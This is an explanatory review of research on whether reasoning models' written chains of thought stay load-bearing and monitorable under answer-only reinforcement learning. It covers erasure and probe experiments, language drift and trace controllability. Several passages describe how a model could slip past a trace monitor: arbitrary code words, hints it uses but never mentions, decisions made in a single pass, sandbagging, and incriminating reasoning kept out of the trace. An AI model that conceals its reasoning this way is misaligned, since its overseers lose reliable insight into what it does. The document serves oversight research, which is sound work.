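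If a model gets 80% of long A₅ words right, η must be at least about 0.78. A successful model's traces need steps that build on one another, and the number of successive rounds must grow with the length of the input.

Under locality, the model must do all its serial work while writing the trace. It produces its answer in one pass after the trace, so a shallow circuit must be able to get an equally accurate answer from the question and the finished trace.

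### What happens when researchers erase the trace

He and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers, most with four layers, trained from scratch on words of 8 to 128 letters. Models that learned to write the running product after each letter answered correctly at every length. When the researchers replaced the trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy on A₅ fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, around the guessing rate of 1.7%.

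Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer didn't remove this dependence. Models that had already learned to write a trace were trained with GRPO or one of two similar algorithms on 32-letter words. After this training, their accuracy was between 71% and 80% with the trace and between 1.4% and 1.9% without it.

Other models learned to answer without writing a trace. Training supplied the correct running product at every position, so a lack of feedback can't explain their failures. A two-layer model could still track the product through only about the first 8 letters of an A₅ word, a four-layer model through about 30, and an eight-layer model through about 110. Extra layers let a model track longer words in a single pass, but for any fixed number of layers, some words were too long.

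The same experiments included two groups for which a shallow circuit can compute the whole product. In ℤ₆₀ (addition modulo 60), order doesn't matter, so counting is enough. In A₄ × ℤ₅, order matters, but a more complicated shallow circuit still works.

| Group | Guessing rate | Accuracy from counting alone | Ceiling for long words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℤ₆₀ | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A₄ × ℤ₅ | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
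| S₅ | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A₅ | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

On words of 128 letters, models trained without a trace matched the accuracies in the counting column. They reached only 1/4 on A₄ × ℤ₅, where the ceiling is 1, because they didn't learn the rest of the shallow method. Models trained with a trace fell to the guessing rate on every group when the trace was erased. They had come to rely on it even for ℤ₆₀, which another model of the same kind could solve without one. A large drop after erasure therefore shows that the model uses its trace, but it is only weak evidence that the task requires one.

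Training can also fail where the theorems do not rule out success. In one test, four-layer models could write down only every k-th running product. This trace still grows with the input, and each step multiplies only a few letters, which one pass can easily do. Yet every model that skipped any products did no better than guessing.

He and colleagues then gave the A₅ task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing it in words as a series of rotations of an object. With its full trace, Qwen3-32B got 62% of four-letter words right and 29% of eight-letter words. With filler or no trace, no model exceeded 3% at any length. This result agrees with the theorem but hardly tests it, because the theorem is about long inputs and, without a trace, these models also failed on the two groups with a ceiling of 1.

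Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on ordinary mathematics without written reasoning. The researchers tested models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, editing the models' traces and then forcing an immediate answer. Replacing the trace with filler lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. The edited traces are unlike anything the models normally write, so their unfamiliarity might explain some of the loss. But four different ways of erasing the trace gave accuracies within 11 points of one another, so a quirk of one kind of filler is an unlikely explanation.

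Cutting the trace short had a more gradual effect. Qwen3-32B solved 13% of the AIME 2024 problems when given the first quarter of its trace, 33% with the first half and 60% with the first three quarters. The shortened traces already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, respectively. For the most part, the model answered correctly when the shortened trace already stated the answer.

This also explains why shuffling the sentences of a finished trace changed accuracy by only 4.5 points at most on any model and benchmark. The model needed the right order while it was writing, since each step used earlier ones. In a finished trace, a sentence such as "so the total is 204" means the same wherever it stands, and the model can find it in one pass. Shuffling the individual tokens breaks up that sentence. The number may stay intact, but it is no longer connected to "the total" and sits among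 many other numbers from the working. Accuracy fell to the level of an empty trace, which for Qwen3-32B was zero on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled traces still contained the answer string. He and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 Qwen3 checkpoints trained with GRPO, whether the training rewarded correct answers or gave rewards at random.

Editing a finished trace tests whether the answer depends on the text the model reads just before answering. If a researcher deletes a line about the model's motives and the answer stays the same, the line may still have influenced the reasoning steps after it.

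### What the need for a trace protects

On a serial task, the theorems rule out one way that answer-only training might spoil the trace. Because the bounds hold for any weights, no training method can produce a model that stays well above the accuracy ceiling for answering without written reasoning unless some of what it writes helps compute the answer. A plausible explanation that a shallow process could compose from the question alone would not support that accuracy.

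If the answer is long, the model can do the work there instead of in the trace. The theorems assume the answer is one token or a fixed number of tokens. But a program or a series of tool calls adds more serial steps, which He and colleagues count together with those in the trace. A coding model could in principle write a nearly empty trace and work out the problem in its code comments.

The written work also doesn't have to be readable. Suppose a model invents an arbitrary name for each of the 60 permutations in A₅, such as "lantern" for 2 3 4 5 1 and "gravel" for 2 5 4 1 3. It can get from "lantern" and the letter b to "gravel" as easily as it could with the numbers. Its accuracy would be the same, and erasing the trace would lower it by the same amount, but a reader without the list of names would learn nothing from the trace. He and colleagues state that their results don't require a faithful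 or human-readable trace, and Necessity and Depth also hold for models that pass hidden vectors from one step to the next instead of words. Experiments are needed to find out whether answer-only training does make wording drift in this way.

A trace can be hard to check even when it is written in plain words. A monitor that reads it in one forward pass can perform only shallow computations, so it can verify a step only if such a computation derives that step from the question and a few earlier steps. It can check the rows of the A₅ table by comparing each row with the one above. If the trace skipped from the first row of a long table to the last, the monitor would have to redo the missing work, which it could do by writing out its own reasoning but not in one pass.

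A larger problem for someone watching for misbehaviour is that the task may not need the content they are looking for. Suppose a user hints at the answer to an A₅ problem, and half of the model's traces include the remark "the user seems to expect 1 5 3 2 4". If the model calculates equally well with or without the remark, a reward based only on the answer does nothing to preserve it. If the remark sometimes led the model to abandon the calculation, training would make the remark rarer, as with the frank traces in the earlier example, but leave every row of the calculation in place. The model would still need the trace to solve the problem, but a reader would learn less from it about the hint.

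A reward for short responses would make this worse. He and colleagues argue that, without losing accuracy, developers can shorten traces until only the steps that rely on earlier steps remain. Doubts, asides and comments about the user are among the first things that such a reward could remove.

Misbehaving can also take far less serial work than doing the task properly. An honest solution to a hard problem may need thousands of tokens, while copying a hinted answer needs almost none, and the model may decide to copy within a single pass. If a scheme is long and each move depends on the outcome of the last, the model would have to work through it somewhere in its output, though not necessarily in words that a person could follow. Whether a scheme has to be written out also depends on the model. More layers let the small transformers follow longer words in one pass, and the largest open model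 kept the most accuracy on MATH-500 without its trace. A plan that one model has to write out may therefore fit inside a single pass of its successor.

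## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Reasoning is post hoc if the model's answer is fixed before the trace begins, so that the model would give the same answer after a different trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls such an answer "pre-committed". A trace is load-bearing if the model needs its content to reach the answer, as it needs the running products in the A₅ task.

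A model can write the same reasoning whether it is working out an answer or already has one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to reason post hoc. One question asks for the fewest swaps that make the binary string 10001111001110 alternate, or −1 if that is impossible. The string has eight ones and six zeros, so the answer is −1. The researchers added the correct answer to the prompt, asked for "plausible reasoning", and trained the model to write the original trace. They trained an ordinary model on the same trace, so someone who saw only the trace couldn't tell which model wrote it.

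Post-hoc reasoning is easy to confuse with other faults. A trace is unfaithful if it misdescribes how the model got its answer, for instance if the model copies the user's suggestion but writes that it compared all the options. It is incomplete if it omits something that mattered, such as two figures that the model dropped from a sum. It is illegible if a reader can't follow it, for instance because it calls permutations "lantern" and "gravel". A post-hoc trace can have none of these faults. A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "I remember that it's Canberra" and then answer Canberra. That sentence is honest, but the model would give the same answer without it.

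In experiments, the faults also tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful traces mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, and found that models gave the same answer with and without a trace mostly where that belief was strong.

A single trace can also contain both reasoning that the answer depends on and reasoning written after the answer is settled. Suppose a model has to pick a supplier and state the total cost, and a line in one supplier's brochure has already determined its choice. The trace multiplies 347 units by the unit price, adds freight, and then praises that supplier's delivery record. The model needs the multiplication to get the total right, but it would pick the same supplier without the praise. A test that erases the whole trace would show a large effect, even though the stated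 reason did not affect the choice.

### Cutting the trace short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, was among the first papers to test traces by altering them. The simplest such test cuts the trace short and forces an immediate answer, as He and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B. If the model gives the same answer with an empty trace as with the full one, the full trace was probably written after the answer was settled.

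Cox and colleagues replaced whole reasoning traces with an ellipsis. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of two-option question, using cases that each model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But a model that guesses between two options without its trace will match its earlier answer half the time, so a 20% change could mean that up to 40% of the answers depended on the trace.

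Cutting the trace at several points also shows where the answer becomes fixed, which can be well before the end. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured the causal influence of successive steps and found a point after which more reasoning had little effect on the answer or made it worse. On grade-school maths problems, this point came at the fifth of six steps.

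A researcher can also let the model continue from the cut instead of forcing an answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, sampled 128 continuations from each cut and counted how many reached the right answer. This estimates V(c), the success rate that drives the gradient, for a partial trace. The model may still need a step that doesn't raise this rate. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that the model reliably redoes whenever someone deletes it. Forcing an answer would reveal that the model needs the multiplication, because the model couldn't redo it first.

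Resampling can also reveal lucky guesses. In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems, the success rate stayed near zero until the very end and then jumped. The same happened in 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct solutions and none of Qwen3-32B's. Bachmann and colleagues link almost all of these jumps to guessing. A guessed answer like this wasn't settled in advance, but the reasoning before it didn't support it either.

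### Corrupting the trace or planting a hint

A researcher can also insert a mistake into the trace that points to the wrong answer. If the model's answer changes, the model is using the trace, but it may not need it. Cox and colleagues saw this on a task about spotting anachronisms, where traces improved accuracy least. The models could answer without any reasoning, yet a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers. If the answer stays the same, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the trace or corrected the mistake.

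To plant a hint, the researcher asks a question twice, once alone and once with a suggested answer, such as a note that a professor favours C. If the model reliably switches to C, the hint caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested the faithfulness of models that write out their reasoning. If the model switches and the trace never mentions the hint, that is good evidence that the trace omits a cause, but it doesn't show when the model settled on C. The hint may have determined the answer before the model wrote any of the trace, or it may have influenced the reasoning in the trace, for example by making the model stop checking once a calculation happened to give C. The method also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

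### Reading the answer before the trace begins

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a model from its activations, the numbers computed inside the network. Cox and colleagues built one from the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the first word of the trace. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for questions it answered "no". The result is a direction, and the more closely a new question's activations align with it, the more the probe favours "yes".

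They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
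| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe does worst on logical deduction, where the trace helps most. Its AUC on that task ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models, which fits the idea that the models work out much of the answer while writing.

A probe can predict an answer that the model hasn't computed yet, because features of the question may reveal which answer the reasoning will reach. So Cox and colleagues also steered the model by adding the "yes" or "no" direction to its activations while it wrote. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In others, it stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

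However, the steering continued at every token, so it shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the answer was final before the trace began. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on a reasoning model, few answers changed on any task.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models decided early whether to call a tool. A probe could read the decision with high confidence before the trace, in some cases before a single reasoning token. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often used its trace to justify the reversed decision instead of resisting it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used probes and planted hints to detect, before a model had written any reasoning, that it would rationalise a hinted answer.

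### What answer-only training did on 40 tasks

These tests don't show whether rewarding answers makes reasoning more or less post hoc. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measured reasoning traces before and after such training.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a version of cutting the trace short. Let p(k) be the probability that the model gives its actual answer when forced to respond after k tokens of trace, and p(T) the same probability after the whole trace. Then

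CIR = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities, and it is zero when they are equal. In bits, the divergence between 5% and 95% is about 0.71, so CIR is about 0.36 if the probability jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through the trace. If it jumps after the first tenth, CIR is only 0.07, even though that first tenth produced the whole change. CIR is also near zero for a model that is equally unsure throughout, so a low score suggests an early decision but doesn't prove one.

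The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can follow the trace. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the trace and gave the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 with some steps missing, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. Scores from a second verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, correlated with the first verifier's scores at 0.97.

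The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with no earlier reasoning training of this kind. Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checkable puzzles and exercises, where the model's starting accuracy was middling. The tasks included geometry, ciphers, sudoku and matrix manipulation. For each task, the researchers ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarding the answer and limiting reasoning to 1,024 tokens.

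CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks whose traces scored well at the start tended to score well at the end, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

On matrix manipulation, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices. In the most extreme example, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, was solving futoshiki, a number-grid puzzle, and by the end of training its whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt template.

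Yu and colleagues then trained the 3B model to answer directly, without writing a trace. On the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, direct answering did about 5 points better on average. On the rest, training with a trace did 18 points better. So the low CIR and SR scores were mostly on tasks that this model could learn without writing a trace.

On such tasks V(c) hardly differs between traces, so the reward does little to encourage useful reasoning. The updates to the answer tokens also teach the model to produce the answer directly from the question. That raises p(k) at the early cut points and lowers CIR, even if the traces stay the same.

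Other models and tasks gave mixed results. Most tasks ended with low CIR and SR on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while SR generally rose on Qwen2.5-7B. On the hardest MATH competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The paper's main text reports that both measures rose on advanced geometry, but an appendix reports that both fell for the same 3B model. Small models trained on one kind of puzzle at a time differ considerably from a frontier reasoning model, but they show that an answer-only reward doesn't always make a model use its trace.

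### Two remedies and what they cost

Yu and colleagues first tried showing the model better reasoning before the reinforcement learning began. They took eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving the final answers out of the training target. Reinforcement learning on answers then gave these approximate results:

| Example traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
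|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The model evidently could use written steps on these puzzles, but reinforcement learning alone hadn't led it to do so.

The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Raising either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with paraphrases of the question removed. They still saw gains.

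But a reward based on CIR or SR is computed from the trace, so a developer who uses it no longer has an unscored trace. Both also reward whatever helps determine the answer, so in the supplier example they would favour the multiplication and give the model no reason to mention the brochure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a related reward for traces that are informative about the model's own output. It needs no labels or monitor, and it made the trace more relevant to the final answer, but it also scores the trace.

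### What models can do without a trace

What a model can do without writing any reasoning, its no-trace capability, depends on more than the length of the problem. In experiments on 23 million logic statements, the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) found that traces helped on varied problems with a few steps each, but that models that answered directly did better, by up to 50 percentage points, on tasks with little variety and long chains of steps. The circuit theorems still limit what a single pass can do as problems grow, but many tasks are well within that limit.

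The limit that matters in practice is moving, and perplexity is one way to track it. It measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token | earlier tokens))

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that AI developers could share, and published OpenAI's figures.

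*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collected evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining strongly correlates with how much its fine-tuned versions can do without writing out their reasoning, with lower perplexity going with greater ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had reported an effect in the same direction in November 2026. A likely reason is that pretraining grades every prediction after one forward pass. People often write a result without its working, so a model that predicts their text well has to do some of that working internally.

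Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction itself. Architecture matters too. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so fits more sequential steps into one pass.

If the link holds, the change is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years when most progress came from reasoning and other later training. They then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model does even better. Different tokenizers and test texts make such figures hard to compare, and OpenAI's held-out sample was small.

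Smaller models are still weak at silent reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could take two linked steps to find a birth year without naming the person in between. Most did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, and it mostly vanished when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

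As a model gets better at answering without a trace, rewarding correct answers does less to preserve useful reasoning. Suppose half of a model's traces contain real working and half contain filler, and the model succeeds 90% of the time after working and 10% of the time after filler. At the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.5, the share of traces with real working rises from 50% to 80%. If a later model succeeds 85% of the time after filler, the same reward raises the share only from 50% to 51%.

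The weaker pressure doesn't by itself make the later model's traces worse. They may keep the habits the model had before reinforcement learning, but on these tasks drift or spillover from the answers could change them with almost no loss of reward. A developer can restore some pressure by training on problems the model still can't solve without writing out its reasoning. That protects the reasoning it writes for those problems, but not any mention of choices the model can make in a single pass.

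## What answer-only reinforcement learning does to wording and legibility

Rewarding only the answer can make a model's traces easier to monitor, at least for a while. It can also make them harder to read, or barely change them. The outcome seems to depend on the training tasks and on how much of them the model could already do.

### Monitorability over 800 training steps

Some researchers had reported that monitorability improves early in answer-only training even though nothing rewards it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this effect is. They took two models that already wrote long traces, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, and trained copies of each with GRPO for 800 steps on maths, code, science, instruction following or a mixture. The reward was the task score plus 0.1 times a format score, and neither score depended on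 what the trace said.

To measure monitorability, they added hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor favouring option B or a line of leaked grading code that accepts only B. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, acted as the monitor. It was given the hint and the trace and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer, counting only traces that mentioned it explicitly.

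The score is the monitor's true positive rate (the share of hint-driven answers it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of other answers it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

A model will sometimes choose the hinted option without needing the hint, so the formula corrects for that. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% without it. The hint then accounts for 45 of those 60 points, or 75% of the matching answers. If the monitor flags 45% of the matching answers, the true positive rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. Xiong and colleagues calculate one true negative rate for prompts without a hint and another for hinted prompts where the model answered something else, then take the geometric mean. If these rates are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is

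0.60 × √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.51

The table gives the changes in this score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Maths, code and science | +0.12 | +0.05 |
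| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The method of calculation exaggerates this pattern somewhat. The early gain compares the starting score with the highest score in the first 300 steps, so random fluctuation alone would make it positive. The later change is measured from that peak, so a score that fell back to its usual level would count as a loss. This could explain the −0.04 for maths. Still, in most tests the full curves rise quickly, then level off or decline slightly.

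The set of questions used to compute the score can also change during training. The score excludes any question where the hint didn't make the hinted answer more likely, so if a model learns to resist hints on some questions, it is then scored only on the others.

After training on science, Qwen3-4B's monitorability was slightly lower on science tests and much lower on code tests. It was also much lower on a test of sandbagging, in which the prompt gives the model a reason to hide what it knows. Across checkpoints, monitorability correlated positively with accuracy for some combinations of model and subject and negatively for others.

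Training on harder problems produced smaller gains. Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on maths problems it had solved in at least half of 16 attempts, and its average score was 0.39. With problems it had solved one to eight times, the average was 0.21, and the score on maths tests alone was only 0.06. They suggest that right answers were too rare for the model to learn any consistent way of reasoning from the reward, much as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task when every starting point is distant.

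### Instruction data and attention to the prompt

Instruction-following data consists of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Adding it to the mixture of maths, code and science raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.50 for the smaller model. Xiong and colleagues also tried 600 steps on the mixture followed by 600 steps on instructions alone, which gave 0.64 and 0.57. Those runs were 50% longer than the others, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement. When trained only on instruction data, the smaller model peaked at 0.39, below the 0.42 it reached on the mixture without instructions.

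Two internal measurements, entropy and attention, tended to change with the monitorability score. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it favours a few. Checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher monitorability, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. Attention is the weight a transformer gives to each earlier token while processing the current one. Monitorability was higher when the trace and the answer gave more attention to the prompt, and lower when the answer gave more attention to the trace. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from the model concentrating its probability on fewer tokens and attending more to the prompt, not from relying more on its reasoning.

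The test may be biased towards this result. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt is more likely to mention it, whether or not the reasoning determines the answer. Instruction training rewards this kind of attention. Xiong and colleagues warn that a high score could therefore give a "false sense of monitorability".

Their conclusion about reliance is less certain because attention weights don't show what caused an answer. In a more direct test, they altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher monitorability scores followed the altered traces more closely on most tasks, which suggests that this model's reliance on the trace rose with the score. The relationship was less consistent in the smaller model.

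### Language drift

A trace can mention everything that matters and still be hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects examples of language drift, which is movement away from the way people ordinarily write. A mild example, which imitates the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," meaning that only owners can merge. A much worse example, which includes the line "Ear illusions," is a trace that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote during an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

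Words can also change meaning while the sentences stay grammatical. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model on school maths, and in one trace it treated the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. This single example could equally be an ordinary mistake.

They define drift as

drift = average over questions of KL(human text ‖ model text)

Here "text" means the trace and answer together. The divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to text people might write, and infinite when it gives none. Sullivan and Koller can prove things about the divergence, but they don't try to calculate it, since nobody knows the true distribution of human text.

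Their first theorem is that answer-only reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. One can mix the original model with a second model that, for each question, writes the trace a person would be least likely to write and then answers correctly. As the second model's share of the mixture increases, the average reward never falls, but drift grows without limit.

They also prove that supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, because a model that made the training examples extremely unlikely would have a high loss.

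### What the proofs assume

In the first theorem, a training run is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls. The theorem therefore shows that a model can drift without losing reward, but not that gradient updates would make it drift. The gradient of expected reward implies that a strange trace gains probability systematically only if right answers follow it more often than average. The construction also assumes that the model can answer correctly after any text, but a transformer can't do this on a long A₅ problem unless the text contains useful intermediate steps.

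The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, no response's probability at the optimum falls by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so training can add at most 1/β to the drift, or 2 when β is 0.5.

The limit for supervised fine-tuning is finite but may be very large. It depends on the largest ratio, across all possible texts, of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the training data. Sullivan and Koller accept that a given fine-tuning run could drift further than a given reinforcement learning run.

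They make a stronger claim in a third theorem, that any limit on drift also limits the reward. This is true under their definition of drift, but that definition covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write first, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 99.99% the drift is 0.60, and it approaches infinity as accuracy approaches 100%, because the model has stopped making mistakes that people still make, even though its reasoning still matches theirs.

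Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this result, but they argue that on a question where people usually reason wrongly, a model that kept the human traces but answered correctly would have to use the words in a new sense. It might instead ignore the trace and find the answer in a single pass. Either way, a reader would learn less about the answer from the trace, so the argument identifies a risk to monitorability, but it doesn't show that a model has to write stranger text to earn more reward.

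Sullivan and Koller didn't test whether such a trade-off exists in practice. They point to DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, which made traces more readable but somewhat reduced performance. A loss of monitorability need not be permanent, however. Bakker and Anwar applied their reward for informative traces to three models whose traces had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

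### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers disagree about how much new behaviour reinforcement learning creates. According to The Decoder, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that it made models more likely to succeed on the first try but didn't let them solve problems the original model couldn't. On this view, training "sharpens" the model by making it use its existing successful methods more often. Sullivan and Koller cite contrary work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who saw new behaviour emerge on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. They suspect that drift is a side effect of such discovery, because a model trying new ways to solve a problem may also find new ways to write about it.

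To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with five runs per model and method. The two methods were DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a reward for the final answer, and supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's written solutions. The base models tended to answer a question and then write more questions and answers. Since the reward counted only the last answer in the output, a model could solve the problem and still receive no reward.

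| Model | Right first answer, before training | Right last answer, before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

About two thirds of Qwen's improvement could come simply from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more of the task.

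Sullivan and Koller then gave partial traces to three other small models, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer each trace was leading to. They summarised the difference in the readers' success on traces from the two training methods as an area under a curve, where negative values mean that the reinforcement learning traces were harder to follow. The area was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave almost the same results, so the gap isn't only because one method produced more wrong answers.

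This fits their hypothesis, but fine-tuning taught the models to imitate clearly written solutions, which may have made their traces more readable. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning left Llama's and Gemma's traces less legible than fine-tuning did, but not that it made them less legible than before. With only three models, something else about Qwen could also explain why it differed.

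Gemma's smaller gap also complicates the link between difficulty and drift. Sullivan and Koller attribute the smaller gap to Gemma's low success rate, which gave the algorithm few rewards to learn from. Drift may therefore require a task that is new to the model but not so hard that the model almost always fails.

In another experiment, they replaced the three readers with models from the other runs of the same kind. The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning understood one another's traces less well than the fine-tuned models did, with areas of −0.17 and −0.09. Their separate runs had apparently diverged. Qwen's reinforcement learning models understood one another's traces much better than its fine-tuned models did, with an area of 0.56.

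When Sullivan and Koller swapped one of these harder traces for a different one, the probability of the model's original answer fell substantially in both the Llama and the Gemma runs. A model's answer can thus depend on a trace that is difficult for another model to use.

### Control over the trace

Drift can make a trace less readable even without an instruction in the prompt. Trace controllability is a model's ability to change its reasoning text on request. It matters because a model with that ability could also keep incriminating material out of the trace.

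OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured how often models follow instructions about their reasoning traces. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of traces that complied.

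Scores for the frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Many of the models detected that they were breaking the instruction and wrote so in the trace, but kept breaking it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised compliance slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and models that reasoned for longer scored lower.

In the case OpenAI described, reinforcement learning on maths lowered the controllability score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math by a factor of more than ten. One likely reason is that the reward depends only on correct answers, so the model can stop following instructions about its reasoning trace without losing reward.

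In November 2026, OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. This doesn't contradict the earlier fall, which occurred in one 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, because the later claim is only that such training can have this effect. A developer's full training mixture usually includes many tasks that reward following instructions, and a model might carry that skill over into its trace. It could also learn the skill from examples written by other models.

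METR (2026) provides some evidence that the habit is easy to teach. It fine-tuned models on ReasonIF, a different set of instructions about reasoning, and then gave them OpenAI's test. Compliance rose by 5.9% on average, or 5.0% excluding an instruction to use capital letters that closely resembled one in ReasonIF. The fine-tuning targeted this skill, so the result doesn't show how much an answer-only reward would contribute.

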